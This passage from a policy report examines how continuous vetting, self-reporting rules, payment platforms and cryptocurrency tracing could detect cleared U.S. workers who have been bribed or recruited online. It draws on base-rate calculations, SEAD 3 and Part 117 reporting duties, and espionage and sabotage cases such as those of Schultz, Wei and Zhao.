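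The 9 percent rejection rate suggests that about one in eleven statements contains a serious factual or legal mistake, even though an investigator and an adjudicator have normally examined the case before it reaches DOHA. The error rate among fresh alerts is probably higher, so agencies should be careful about suspending people based on an alert alone. An attendee at the March meeting asked whether DCSA would start reporting how many people it refuses a clearance, and the question was still open when the minutes came out in June.

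### The base-rate problem

The hardest part of finding bribed workers among the alerts is that there are so few of them. Taylor and Snow's estimate of fewer than one traitor per 100,000 people with access would mean at most 40 among four million. Suppose that there are 40 bribed workers at a given time, and that in a year a quarter of them do something that produces a relevant alert. That share, the sensitivity of the checks, is a guess, and probably a generous one given how few illicit payments banks report. The calculation is then short:

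- New alerts in a year: 4,000,000 × 0.0113 × 4 = 180,800
- Bribed workers who produce a relevant alert: 40 × 0.25 = 10
- Alerts for each bribed worker found: 180,800 ÷ 10 = 18,080

The share of alerts that concern a bribe does not depend on the size of the workforce. It equals b × s ÷ a, where b is the base rate, s is the sensitivity and a is the number of new alerts per person per year. Here that is 0.00001 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0452, or about 0.006 percent. Halving the number of people with clearances would halve the workload but leave this share unchanged.

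The table changes the assumptions. Every row is hypothetical except for the total of 180,800 alerts, which comes from the council's average.

| Scenario | Bribed workers | Sensitivity | Alerts reviewed | Bribed workers flagged | Alerts per bribed worker flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 40 | 25% | 180,800 | 10 | 18,080 |
| Checks notice few bribes | 40 | 5% | 180,800 | 2 | 90,400 |
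| Checks notice every bribe | 40 | 100% | 180,800 | 40 | 4,520 |
| Ten times as much bribery | 400 | 25% | 180,800 | 100 | 1,808 |
| Ten times as much bribery, all of it noticed | 400 | 100% | 180,800 | 400 | 452 |
| Reviewers look only at the most relevant tenth of alerts | 40 | 25% | 18,080 | 10 | 1,808 |

Even the most favourable row leaves more than 450 alerts for each bribed worker. Checks that caught every bribed worker would still leave 40 real cases among 180,000 alerts. Sorting the alerts well lowers the ratio of alerts to bribed workers as much as a tenfold rise in the number of bribed workers would.

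Bribed workers can also trigger alerts for reasons unrelated to the bribe. At the average rate, 40 workers would produce about two new alerts a year even if no recruiter had approached them. A reviewer might see that a bribed worker has fallen behind on a car loan, arrange a repayment plan and close the case without learning about the bribe. An official who later counted this worker as "flagged by continuous vetting" would wrongly credit the system with detecting the bribe.

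Reviewing alerts in stages can isolate the few that concern bribes, if each stage is accurate enough. A first review that dismissed 99 percent of the irrelevant alerts and kept 90 percent of the relevant ones would leave about 1,800 alerts, nine of which would concern a bribe. A second review of the same quality, based on independent evidence such as bank records, would leave about 26 cases, eight of them real, which investigators could pursue properly. Two reviews that accurate would be hard to achieve. The second would need records that agencies can request only on specific grounds, and the first would rely on people who might never see a real bribe in their careers. These reviewers will learn to accept the innocent explanation, which is correct in nearly every case. Officials wrongly believed that Aldrich Ames had married into money, a conclusion that would have been reasonable for most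 people in his position.

If each new alert took an hour to review, a year's alerts would need about 100 full-time staff, or ten for every bribed worker flagged. Ten salaries is a small price for stopping somebody like Ames. The same staff would also find workers with drinking problems, growing debts and criminal charges, which is most of what continuous vetting is for. The low base rate is therefore a poor reason to abolish the checks, but it does mean that an ordinary reviewer with an ordinary queue can't be expected to recognise the one alert in 18,000 that involves a bribed worker.

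None of the figures from DCSA, the council, GAO or DOHA shows how many bribed or coerced workers continuous vetting has caught. Neither the number of alerts nor the number of revoked clearances can substitute for that figure. A revocation for unpaid debts, for example, is counted the same way whether or not a recruiter had been paying the worker. Tom Giancoli, DCSA's branch chief for personnel security, said in September 2026 that the agency was collecting more information on how it manages and resolves alerts. It would help to record which source produced each alert and what the reviewer eventually found.

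DCSA could also estimate the sensitivity of its checks without waiting for new espionage cases. It could take the financial histories of people already convicted of espionage or bribery, reconstruct the records that today's sources would have held on them, and mix these into the alerts that reviewers see, in a test that affected no real worker. The sample would be small and would leave out everyone who was never caught, but the test would replace the 25 percent in the calculation above with a number based on evidence. It would also show whether cases are missed because no alert appears or because a reviewer closes the alert.

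## What cleared workers must report themselves

A recruiter's first message does not appear in bank or court records, so automated checks cannot find it, but the worker who receives it can report it. Federal rules require cleared workers to report many such contacts, along with changes in their finances and private lives. An early report could reach security officials before anyone has been paid.

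### Duties at each clearance level

The main rule is ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017), or SEAD 3. Workers must report a listed activity before they take part in it or, if they can't, as soon as possible after it starts. An agency may revoke the clearance of a worker who fails to report. One listed activity is attempted elicitation, or trying to draw information out of someone, often through conversation that seems ordinary.

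| Subject | What the worker must report | Who must report it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence | Any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity | Everyone |
| Foreign nationals | Continuing ties of affection, personal obligation or intimacy; any contact that involves exchanging personal information | Everyone |
| Foreign travel | The itinerary of a private trip, normally for approval in advance | Everyone |
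| Approaches | Attempted elicitation, exploitation, blackmail, coercion or enticement to obtain classified or other legally protected information | Everyone |
| Debt | Bankruptcy; any debt more than 120 days overdue | Everyone |
| Financial gains | Any unusual gain of $10,000 or more, such as an inheritance or winnings | Top Secret and equivalent posts |
| Foreign assets | Bank accounts, property and direct involvement in a business | Top Secret and equivalent posts |
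| Household | Marriage, live-in partners, and foreign roommates who stay more than 30 days | Top Secret and equivalent posts |

Workers at every level must also report arrests, treatment for alcohol or drugs, and journalists who seek protected information.

A Secret holder who suddenly receives $50,000 therefore has no duty under SEAD 3 to report it, unless the agency has added its own rule. This gap is strange, since a recruiter may value a Secret holder's access to a building or network as much as any document. Extending the duty to Secret holders would add little work but would not catch many bribes, because few people who have taken a bribe will declare it, and over a third of the paid spies in Herbig's database received less than $10,000 in total.

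SEAD 3 also requires cleared workers to report one another for unexplained affluence, excessive debt, crime, alcohol or drug abuse, misuse of government computers and refusal to follow security rules. This duty would have covered Aldrich Ames's spending in Rome, but colleagues who believed that his wife was rich might not have thought it worth reporting. Security officers should ask staff to report what they saw and let investigators work out the explanation.

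### How contractors report

Contractor employees report to their company's facility security officer, who enters the report in a Defense Department personnel security system. Under Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the company must also report adverse information about cleared employees, suspicious contacts with them, and attempts to enter its cleared facility without authorization, according to eCFR's *Reporting requirements*. The company must promptly report any actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage at its sites to the FBI in writing.

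Companies cannot file reports based on "rumor or innuendo", which protects employees from gossip but could make a security officer hesitate to report a colleague's vague suspicion. To encourage reporting, the rule includes a statement that a company might not be liable for defamation over a report it was required to make.

DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter 2021-02* (2021) explains how contractors should apply SEAD 3. It narrows the duty to report an exchange of personal information with a foreign national to cases that meet three conditions:

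1. The worker knows the other person's name and nationality.
2. The worker would not expect the public to have the information, or willingly make it public.
3. The contact has happened more than once, or the worker expects it to happen again.

Under these conditions, workers need not report every chat with a tourist, or contact with a stranger online who gives no name or nationality. A writer for ClearanceJobs still found the official descriptions of foreign contact subjective and ambiguous, and asked whether handing over a business card with a direct phone line would count.

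The letter also clarified the policy on cryptocurrency, which had been unclear, according to ClearanceJobs' *Cryptocurrency Reporting Requirements Clarified for Security Clearance Holders* (2021). Contractor employees must report cryptocurrency that a foreign state backs, hosts or manages, and any wallet hosted by a foreign exchange. The report includes the name of the cryptocurrency, the country of the exchange and the value in dollars. Workers need not report if they are unaware of the foreign connection, or if they hold the cryptocurrency through a widely diversified fund. Because the rule covers who runs the currency or wallet, rather than who sent the money, it is more useful for detecting foreign ties than bribery. The exemption for unaware workers is fair, but it gives dishonest workers an excuse that is hard to disprove.

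### The self-reporting portal

In March 2026, DCSA (2026) launched the Individual Engagement Platform, a website where people can follow the progress of their vetting. The Performance Accountability Council set September 2026 as the date for adding self-reporting. In April, ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's New Pizza Tracker Could Change the Clearance Process* (2026) described the timelines for many planned features as unclear.

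It was also unclear in March whether a report through the portal would satisfy SEAD 3. ClearanceJobs Blog's *DCSA Releases Individual Engagement Platform to Help Applicants Track Their Vetting Status* asked DCSA about this, noting that such reports would bypass the company's security officer, and DCSA replied that the processes were still in development. Reporting directly to DCSA would help workers who are afraid to tell their employer about a debt or an embarrassing contact. But a security officer who never hears about an approach cannot warn the rest of the site, so DCSA should pass reports of approaches on to the officer, without the worker's name where necessary.

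### Who has a reason to report

A worker who refuses a recruiter has little to lose by reporting the approach and may be glad to have it on record. A worker who accepts has every reason to keep quiet. Self-reporting is therefore a poor way to find bribed workers, but it can be a good way to find a recruiter who has approached several people. If each worker who refuses has an independent chance r of reporting, the chance that at least one of n such workers does so is:

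P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 10 percent of workers who turn down a recruiter report the approach (an invented rate), the recruiter has a 10 percent chance of being reported after one worker refuses and an 88 percent chance after 20 do. Officials would still have to trace the recruiter's other contacts to find the worker who said yes.

Some workers may accept a small payment for something harmless, realise only later what the client wanted, and fear that reporting it will end their careers. The adjudicative guidelines in SEAD 4 give them some reason to come forward. Adjudicators must consider whether a worker reported the problem voluntarily and answered questions truthfully and completely. Under the personal conduct guideline, workers get credit for correcting a concealment promptly and in good faith before officials confront them with the facts, and for taking steps to reduce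 their exposure to pressure. Under the foreign influence guideline, promptly reporting foreign contacts, requests or threats can lessen the security concern.

Failing to report a foreign contact can raise a separate personal-conduct concern, according to Tully Legal's *Foreign Contact Reporting Requirements for Security Clearance Holders*. Continuous vetting adds to the risk of not reporting. Jones points out in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* that an alert looks different if the worker has already disclosed the matter.

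Reporting a mistake does not guarantee that workers will keep their clearance, and it does not protect them from prosecution. For someone who has already passed on a secret, a better chance of keeping the clearance matters little compared with a prison sentence. Workers have the most reason to report after the first small mistake, so agencies should explain in training, with examples, how they have treated people who came forward at that point.

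### How often people report

The best figures on reporting come from PERSEREC, the Defense Department research centre. In *Personnel Security Underreporting* (2019), Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues checked whether serious events recorded in other Defense Department databases, mostly between 2014 and 2017, had a matching report in the department's clearance system. About 95 percent of the roughly 200,000 people involved were in the military.

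They tried several definitions of a match. The table uses the most generous one, which accepts a report under any relevant guideline within six months, or within about two years for criminal investigations.

| Event | Number of events | Share with a matching report |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge for drugs | 20,875 | 35% |
| Army criminal investigation | 78,484 | 34% |
| Discharge for criminal misconduct | 27,368 | 20% |
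| Discharge for alcoholism | 2,957 | 19% |
| Alleged sexual assault | 9,523 | 19% |
| Arrest | 687 | 14% |
| Protection order | 182 | 10% |
| Positive drug test | 64,918 | 9% |
| Arrest warrant | 118 | 6% |

The study gives 14.3 percent for arrests and, apparently by mistake, repeats that figure for warrants and protection orders. The lower figures in the table are calculated from the study's counts of 7 of 118 warrants and 19 of 182 protection orders.

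These rates mainly show how often commanders and security managers passed on what they already knew. The drug-testing programme sends every positive result to the person's commander, yet more than 90 percent of the results had no matching report. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers would have missed a drunk-driving arrest that a manager filed only under the alcohol guideline. Most of the events also happened before SEAD 3 took effect. Reporting seems better in more recent figures on continuous vetting, which show that officials already know the content of most alerts. Even so, people who do not report a failed drug test seem unlikely to report that a colleague has made an expensive purchase, such as a boat.

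Dickerhoof and colleagues could not measure how often workers fail to report blackmail, because no database records it. They thought such a failure would be hard to discover unless a friend or confidant mentioned it during a periodic reinvestigation. Those reinvestigations have largely ended, so investigators would now hear about it this way only if something else led them to interview the worker's friends.

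Reluctance to report colleagues is an old problem, which Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003) sought to overcome in *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*. PERSEREC has found that people hold back because they are close to the wrongdoer, are unsure whether the matter is serious, put loyalty to the group first or dislike informing on others. Experts interviewed for PERSEREC (2019) recommended clearer rules, training based on realistic scenarios and better relations between supervisors and security managers. Some also wanted the department to hold people accountable for failing to report. That might work for a commander who ignores a drug test, since there is proof that the commander knew, but it would be much harder to show that a colleague had noticed unexplained wealth.

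ODNI's *Personnel Security* describes another remedy from PERSEREC, a short list of behaviours that could threaten national security and that colleagues should report. A short list makes it easier to decide what is serious, but it does little to overcome the reluctance to report a friend out of loyalty.

### Approaches by an AI or an anonymous client

SEAD 3 doesn't mention AI, and several of its reporting duties depend on who is making the approach. It defines a foreign national as any "person" who is not a U.S. citizen or national, which on an ordinary reading excludes software. It defines a foreign intelligence entity as a foreign organisation or person that carries out intelligence activities. If a foreign service operates an AI, a worker who suspects this must report contact with it. If the AI is acting on its own, or the worker has no idea who operates it, neither duty clearly applies.

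The duty to report attempted elicitation, blackmail or enticement is much broader. It does not specify who must make the attempt, and it applies "regardless of means", so it covers an AI, an anonymous client and an American freelancer who passes on questions without knowing who wants the answers. But the attempt must be to obtain classified or other legally protected information, so the wording does not obviously cover a request to open a door or plug in a device.

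Part 117 fills much of this gap for contractors. It covers attempts to get into a cleared facility "by any means" and attempts to elicit information of any kind from cleared employees. Elicitation by an AI should be reportable too. The clause on elicitation refers to "any individual, regardless of nationality", and a lawyer could argue that an AI is not an individual, but the clause is only one example of the suspicious contacts that companies must report. DCSA's (2021) guidance on personal contact goes further and tells staff to report whenever they suspect that someone is trying to elicit information from them.

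Part 117 does not cover civil servants or soldiers. ODNI could match their reporting duties to Part 117's by requiring them to report any request for non-public information about a protected site or for access to it, whether the request comes from a person or an automated system. SEAD 3 lets agencies add their own requirements, so they need not wait for ODNI.

### An online client who asks about a site

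Suppose an engineer with a Secret clearance works for a defence contractor and writes technical articles in the evenings. A client who gives only a company name offers $200 for an article on industrial cooling systems, likes the result and orders more. Over several months, the client asks questions that relate more and more to the engineer's workplace. The client could be a trade publisher, a foreign officer or an AI, and the engineer cannot tell which.

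| Request | Duty under SEAD 3 | Duty under the contractor rule |
|---|---|---|
| An article based on public sources | None | None |
| Details of the engineer's job and colleagues | None, unless the engineer suspects foreign intelligence | Report as possible elicitation |
| The hours when guards change shift | Report if the law protects the information | Report as possible elicitation and a possible attempt to enter the site |
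| Connecting a device to a computer at the site | Unclear, if the client asks for no protected information | Report as a suspicious contact, and to the FBI as possible espionage or sabotage |

SEAD 3 contains no general requirement to report a second job. Defense Department rules do require people with access to sensitive compartmented information, an especially restricted category of intelligence, to report outside work if it is for foreign interests or involves writing about intelligence, defence or foreign affairs. Even those rules probably would not cover an article on cooling systems.

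The engineer should report the client when the client starts asking about colleagues and job duties, which DCSA's guidance lists as a warning sign. At that point the engineer has done nothing wrong and can stop replying. By the time the client mentions a device, the duty to report is much more obvious, but reporting is harder because the engineer has taken several payments and may already have given away something about the site.

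A worker who does not know who the client is should still report the contact without delay. Under SEAD 3, the report should include names if they are available, along with the dates, the method of contact, the electronic address and the kind of information the client wanted. If a second worker reports the same address or a similar series of questions, DCSA can connect the two approaches without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the messages.

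## Small payments through apps, gig platforms and freelance marketplaces

Three American servicemen who sold military information to contacts linked to China between 2021 and 2024 received about $69,000 in total, less than 3 percent of what Aldrich Ames received. Bribes this small are hard to distinguish from part-time income, and recruiters now often present them as pay for part-time work.

### The Schultz, Wei and Zhao cases

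The totals and dates in the table come from Justice Department announcements, and the averages follow from them.

| | Korbein Schultz | Jinchao Wei | Wenheng Zhao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Army intelligence analyst | Navy machinist's mate | Navy sailor |
| Total received | About $42,000 | More than $12,000 | At least $14,866 |
| Period | May 2022 to March 2024 | March 2022 to August 2023 | August 2021 to May 2023 |
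| Number of payments | At least 14 | Not given | 14 |
| Average payment | About $3,000 | Unknown | About $1,060 |
| Average per month | About $1,900 | About $670 | About $680 |
| Method of payment | Not given | An online payment method | Not given |
| Prison sentence | 84 months | 200 months | 27 months |

Shortly after Schultz received a Top Secret clearance, a supposed client from a geopolitical consulting firm contacted him through a freelance work website, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Army Intelligence Analyst Pleads Guilty to Charges of Conspiracy*. The client asked for analyses of American military planning, particularly on Taiwan and the war in Ukraine. He later wanted technical manuals and operating procedures, and made clear that he would not accept public material. Schultz sent at least 92 sensitive documents, for about $460 each, and tried to recruit a friend who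 had better access. His duties included training other soldiers to handle classified information and reporting suspicious approaches.

Wei served on the amphibious assault ship USS Essex. A Chinese intelligence officer approached him on social media on 14 February 2022, posing as a naval enthusiast who worked for a state-owned shipbuilder. Eight days later, Wei told a friend in the Navy that someone had offered him $500 to walk the pier and see which ships were docked, and that this was obviously espionage. The friend suggested deleting the contact, but the next day Wei moved the conversation to another encrypted app and began spying, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years for Spying*. If either man had reported the offer the day they discussed it, investigators could have known about the intelligence officer before he paid Wei.

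The man who paid Zhao was also a Chinese intelligence officer, who posed as a maritime economic researcher, as The Atlas News (2024) reported. Zhao sent him plans for a large naval exercise in the Pacific and blueprints for a radar system in Okinawa. The officer offered bonuses for controlled and classified information, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 2 Years in Prison*.

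Someone who works eight hours a week at $20 an hour earns about $690 a month, roughly what Wei and Zhao each received. Schultz would have had to work about 22 hours a week at that rate. The earlier test for unexplained money was set to flag gaps above $14,000 a year. Even with full records of spending and savings, it would catch Schultz about nine times in ten, but Wei and Zhao only about one time in five each.

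The government did not explain in any of the announcements what first drew attention to the three men. It credited the FBI and military investigators and, in Zhao's case, IRS Criminal Investigation, but mentioned no bank report or continuous-vetting alert. The government often hides how it finds spies, so financial monitoring may still have played a part.

These cases are part of a wider increase. The Justice Department announced at least five cases in 2025 of current or former government personnel passing information to foreign intelligence services, compared with one or two in a typical recent year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026). In nearly all of them, the first contact was online. Several of the offences began in 2022 or 2024, so some of the increase may reflect the timing of prosecutions rather than of recruitment.

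### Saboteurs recruited through Telegram

Russia's use of paid recruits in Europe gives a better idea of what physical tasks cost. The research foundation International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and the think tank GLOBSEC have identified 151 incidents linked to Russia between February 2022 and February 2026, and 172 perpetrators. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) reports that about 95 percent of the perpetrators had no formal tie to Russian intelligence and that money was the most important motive. Recruiters found many such people through the messaging app Telegram, and others through friends, prisons and older contacts.

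The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research organisation, gathered examples of pay at a workshop in Warsaw in November 2025. The table combines sums from RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* with two that ICCT found in Telegram channels aimed at British residents. Most of the sums are offers, and recruiters often did not pay what they had promised.

| Task | Payment | Reported by |
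|---|---|---|
| Graffiti | A few dollars | RUSI |
| A video of vandalism against a mosque | £100 | ICCT |
| Installing a camera | $400 | RUSI |
| Burning a British police vehicle | £2,500 | ICCT |
| Setting fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius | A used vehicle, but not the promised €10,000 | RUSI |
| Murder and other serious offences | Up to $10,000 | RUSI |

Pay also depended on the recruit. Workshop participants told RUSI that recruiters often offered Ukrainians about a tenth of what they paid people in Western Europe. Some Moldovans accepted as little as $58, according to Daly in *Russia’s Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks*.

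Daly reported that more than half of the 131 perpetrators in ICCT and GLOBSEC's 2025 study knew exactly whom they were working for. The 2026 update found that young recruits often didn't know who the real client was, but 25 of the 26 people with clear pro-Kremlin views knew they were serving Russian intelligence. The group that burned down a London warehouse holding supplies for Ukraine had approached the Russians themselves. A British court sentenced five men for that attack in October 2025. That month, a Polish court also convicted three Ukrainians over sabotage in Poland and the Baltic states.

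Most of these people had no access to secrets, so the prices do not apply directly to cleared workers, who have a career to lose and would probably want more. But an insider's task can be much smaller than arson. The recruiter offered Wei $500 to walk along a pier he was already allowed to enter.

Recruiting strangers online is cheap but inefficient. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* reports that Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian defence research centre, called the practice "trash fishing" because so few approaches succeed. Each person who refuses could also report the recruiter.

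Officials should allow for the possibility that these recruits will do more than one job. Riehle (2026) argues in *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* that the label "disposable" draws attention away from undiscovered agents who are moving on to more complex tasks. *Russia’s low-level agents* (Schuurman, 2026) supports this argument, finding that more than a third of the 145 such agents it studied took part in several operations. ICCT also found that payments often began very small and rose with the difficulty of the task. A rising series of payments from one source should be easier to recognise than a single transfer, but only for someone who can see the whole series. RUSI found that authorities in the European cases typically identified the payment channels only after arrests. Many of those payments were in cryptocurrency, which leaves a different kind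 of record.

### What the companies record

A payment app moves money between people. A gig platform assigns short jobs, such as deliveries, and a freelance marketplace connects clients with writers, designers and programmers. Companies differ, but the table shows what they typically know.

| | Payment app | Gig platform | Freelance marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the work | At most a short note | Task, time and place | Advertisement, messages and often the finished work |
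| Record of the money | Amount, date and both accounts | Fee and payout account | Fee, contract and payout account |
| Check on the person paid | Identity details and a linked bank account or card | Identity, often with a background check | Identity and tax details |
| Check on the payer | Similar, if the payer uses the same app | Usually a payment card and contact details | Usually a payment method, with less scrutiny of the business behind it |
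| Usual route into continuous vetting | A SAR from the app or a bank | A SAR from a bank or payment company | A SAR from a bank or payment company |

A freelance marketplace is the only one of the three likely to hold both the questions a recruiter asks and the price of the answers. Recruiters often leave before those records become incriminating. IC3's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a bulletin published through the FBI's internet crime centre for the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, describes how this works:

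1. Chinese intelligence officers or their associates advertise for analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, and rank applicants by their likely access to sensitive information.
2. They may hold a virtual interview, in which they ask about government contacts or, for military applicants, their unit and base.
3. They commission a trial report on a subject such as trade or China's foreign relations.
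4. They explain that the client needs more privileged information for further reports, and at some point move the conversation to an encrypted app.
5. They pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, often from the account of someone the recruit has never met.

If a recruiter pays through someone else's account, the app's identity check is less useful because it can correctly verify the account holder without identifying the recruiter. The mismatch is also a warning sign, but the recruit is best placed to notice it because the app has no record of who commissioned the work.

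The first two steps of the detection chain usually succeed, because the company makes a record and keeps it. The third usually fails, because suspicious activity reports (SARs) are the only routine way vetting staff learn of these payments. Money transmitters, which include many payment apps, must report suspicious transactions from $2,000, compared with $5,000 for banks. Schultz's average payment was above $2,000 and Zhao's was below it, although companies must also consider transactions together. The larger obstacle is that a payment from a consulting client to a freelancer gives the company little reason for suspicion, whatever the amount.

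An agency that has the credible evidence section 3162 requires can probably use the worker's consent to get records from a payment app as well as a bank, because federal law counts businesses that transmit money as financial institutions. A marketplace's advertisements and messages are not financial records, so investigators would normally need a search warrant, other legal process or the worker's cooperation to read them.

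### What reaches the tax authorities

Payment apps and online marketplaces report some business income to the IRS on Form 1099-K. They must file the form only when someone receives more than $20,000 in more than 200 transactions in a year. A 2021 law lowered this threshold to $600 a year, but the IRS repeatedly delayed the change, and Congress restored the old threshold in July 2025 in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Gig companies that pay their workers directly use Form 1099-NEC instead. The same act raised that form's threshold from $600 to $2,000 for payments made from 2026.

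Schultz received about $23,000 a year on average, but his roughly 14 payments were far fewer than 200. Under the $600 rule, all three men's payments could have totaled enough to require a Form 1099-K, if a company covered by the rule had handled the money as payment for goods or services. For small bribes, the 2025 change therefore often prevents the first step in the chain, the creation of a tax record.

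This has little effect on continuous vetting, because the tax code's confidentiality rule already kept most of these forms from vetting staff. It mainly affects IRS investigators, who helped with Zhao's case and may now have fewer records of a suspect's side income.

### Bribes disguised as pay for trivial work

The first assignment may be lawful work that the recruit actually does. A man offered ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, $300 per analytical article plus "unlimited bonuses", and his messaging account later displayed a different name and a Hong Kong telephone number. Writing an article at that price is ordinary freelance work. If a bank asked about the deposit, the recruit could answer truthfully and show the finished article, or an invoice if the client claimed to be a consulting firm.

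Officials could have something to check if workers had to declare second jobs to their agency. Rules on these declarations differ between agencies and kinds of worker. Guideline L of SEAD 4, on outside activities, lists as concerns work for foreign interests and work for organisations or people who analyse or publish material on intelligence, defence or foreign affairs. It also lists failure to disclose such work when required. Schultz's supposed client fitted both descriptions, and the Defense Department's stricter reporting rule applied to him because he had access to sensitive compartmented information.

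An honest declaration from Schultz in May 2022 would have given the Army the name of a firm to look up. Such checks can reveal a lot. Nextgov/FCW reported that Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, found more than 100 websites tied to a suspected recruitment network. The network included sites registered in China, some of which implied they were based in Boston, Britain or Germany. On one consultancy's news page, journalists found the same article twice, apparently copied from The Hill. A security officer could notice some of this in an hour without seeing anyone's bank account.

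A declaration, like the financial disclosure form, will not expose a corrupt worker who leaves the job off it. Treating all freelance income as suspicious would not help much either. If one in twenty of the roughly four million clearance holders did freelance work (an invented share), there would be 200,000 freelancers. Even if all 40 bribed workers in the earlier base-rate example were among them, only one freelancer in 5,000 would be corrupt.

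Pay that is out of proportion to the work can help identify suspicious payments. The Army has warned soldiers and their families about offers such as $1,000 for a two-page paper. The fee alone is weak evidence, because two dense pages contain about 1,000 words and a good magazine might pay an established writer a dollar a word. It is much stranger for a soldier in his early twenties with no published work. Judging the price requires knowing the task, the amount and the writer's experience. A bank knows the amount, and the agency knows the writer. A declaration listing the client, the subject and the rate of pay would give one reviewer all of this information.

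Questions about the workplace are the strongest sign of the three. A publisher might pay too much for an article on shipping, but it doesn't need to know which ships are in port today. Schultz's client asked for "exclusiveness" and for "CUI and better", meaning controlled unclassified information or more restricted material. The Army has also seen contacts on Reddit and Discord start with harmless questions or ask for an opinion on Taiwan or Ukraine, then ask about more sensitive matters over time. Such questions appear in private messages, so the earliest warning will nearly always have to come from the worker.

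People who have left government are even harder to protect. They may still know secrets, but continuous vetting ends once they no longer hold a position that requires it. About 212,000 federal workers had left their jobs by late January 2026, and recruiters have targeted them with fake consulting offers. Agencies should give departing workers a contact for reporting suspicious offers and explain that their duty to protect secrets continues.

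### Platform detection and later prosecution

Companies that run these platforms could recognise some recruiters by their behaviour, for instance when one client sends similar questions to many people with military experience. LinkedIn regularly reports stopping or removing tens of millions of fake accounts in a six-month period, but much of that total is probably spam and fraud, and it doesn't measure how many intelligence recruiters the company caught or missed. Counts of the accounts closed for seeking protected information, and of the users who had already replied to them, would be more useful.

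Telegram faces less outside scrutiny than its role in European sabotage would justify. It reports 41 million monthly users in the European Union, but experts put the number nearer 75 million, according to RUSI. At the higher figure, Telegram would face much stricter duties on risk management and independent audits. RUSI wants platforms to give investigators data such as device identifiers promptly, and in some cases to report recruitment channels to them unprompted.

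Recruiters who pay through traceable accounts arguably make prosecution easier. At Wei's trial, prosecutors used financial records to connect payments with particular requests for information, according to NextShark's *Former US Navy sailor sentenced in San Diego for Chinese espionage*. The jury also saw photographs of handwritten receipts that Wei had sent to his handler. In Zhao's case, the government could state the total payments to the dollar. Cash would have been harder to count and to match with the work.

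A recruiter's payment account can also lead investigators to other recruits. After an arrest, they can ask the payment company who else received money from the same account and compare the names with the government's list of cleared workers. They need legal authority, and the account may belong to an intermediary with many innocent customers. But because the search starts from a known recruiter, a match is much stronger evidence than an unexplained $1,000 deposit found in a general screening.

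This evidence comes too late to protect the secrets a worker passed on before being arrested. Schultz sold documents for almost two years, and Wei passed on about 60 manuals in a year and a half. Prosecutions might still deter others, though Wei's case gives reason for doubt. He had recently received Navy training on foreign recruitment, and had looked up the case of another sailor convicted of espionage and read the Justice Department's press release about it.

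## Cryptocurrency payments and how far they can be traced

Recruiters paid many of the European saboteurs in cryptocurrency, digital money that people can send each other without a bank. Most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a ledger that anyone can read, but the ledger contains no names. Investigators who already know a recruiter's account can often follow the money to the person who received it. Vetting staff start with a worker's name and don't know whether a payment exists, so tracing helps them much less.

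### What a public ledger shows

Bitcoin, the oldest cryptocurrency, records every transaction in a shared list called a blockchain. Thousands of computers keep copies, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. Each entry gives the time, the amounts, and the addresses that sent and received them.

An address is a string of letters and numbers that works like an account number. Wallet software creates addresses without requiring a name and stores the secret keys that the owner needs to spend from them. One wallet can hold any number of addresses, and its owner may be a person, a company or an AI agent.

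Anyone who knows a cryptocurrency address can look up its balance and every payment into or out of it, whereas vetting staff need a formal request to learn that much about a bank account. The early steps of detection are therefore unusually easy, because each payment leaves a lasting record that officials may freely read. Linking that record to a worker is harder, because the ledger does not show who owns the address, what a payment was for, or which other addresses belong to the same owner.

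### From an address to a person

Analysts try to supply the missing name in four steps:

1. They group addresses that probably have the same owner. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) examined the most common rule for this, which treats all the addresses that pay into a single transaction as one owner's, because the sender normally needs the keys to all of them. Another rule looks for change. As *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) explains, nobody can spend part of a Bitcoin coin, so the surplus goes back to the sender, often at a new address.
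2. They label the groups whose owners they can identify, such as exchanges, online shops and known criminals. Chainalysis, TRM Labs, Elliptic and other firms sell these labels along with tracing software.
3. They follow the money until it reaches an exchange, a business that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money. American exchanges must check their customers' identities.
4. They use legal process to ask the exchange which customer received the money.

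In a hypothetical example, a recruiter holds 30 coins worth $100 each and pays a worker twice. The ledger then shows three transactions (fees are omitted here). Addresses labeled R belong to the recruiter, W to the worker and E to the exchange, but real addresses don't show who owns them.

| Date | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | R1 (30 coins) | W1 (10 coins) and R2 (20 coins) |
| 1 April | R2 (20 coins) | W2 (5 coins) and R3 (15 coins) |
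| 10 April | W1 (10 coins) and W2 (5 coins) | E1 (15 coins) |

Suppose the police arrest the recruiter and find R1 on a phone. The ledger shows that R1 paid W1 and R2, one of which is probably change. In April, somebody spent the coins at W1 and W2 together, so the two addresses probably have one owner. The simplest explanation is that R2 was the change, and the recruiter used it to pay the same person again. E1 has no label, but the exchange soon moves the 15 coins into a large pool that analysts have already labelled. Investigators then ask the exchange whose account it credited with 15 coins on 10 April. The exchange can give them a name, a copy of an identity document and probably a linked bank account.

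The analysts could have guessed wrong about which address received the recruiter's change. If it was W1, the exchange account might be the recruiter's own. The exchange's records would probably reveal the mistake, so a doubtful link does little harm if investigators go on to request them, but it does more if an official acts on the link alone.

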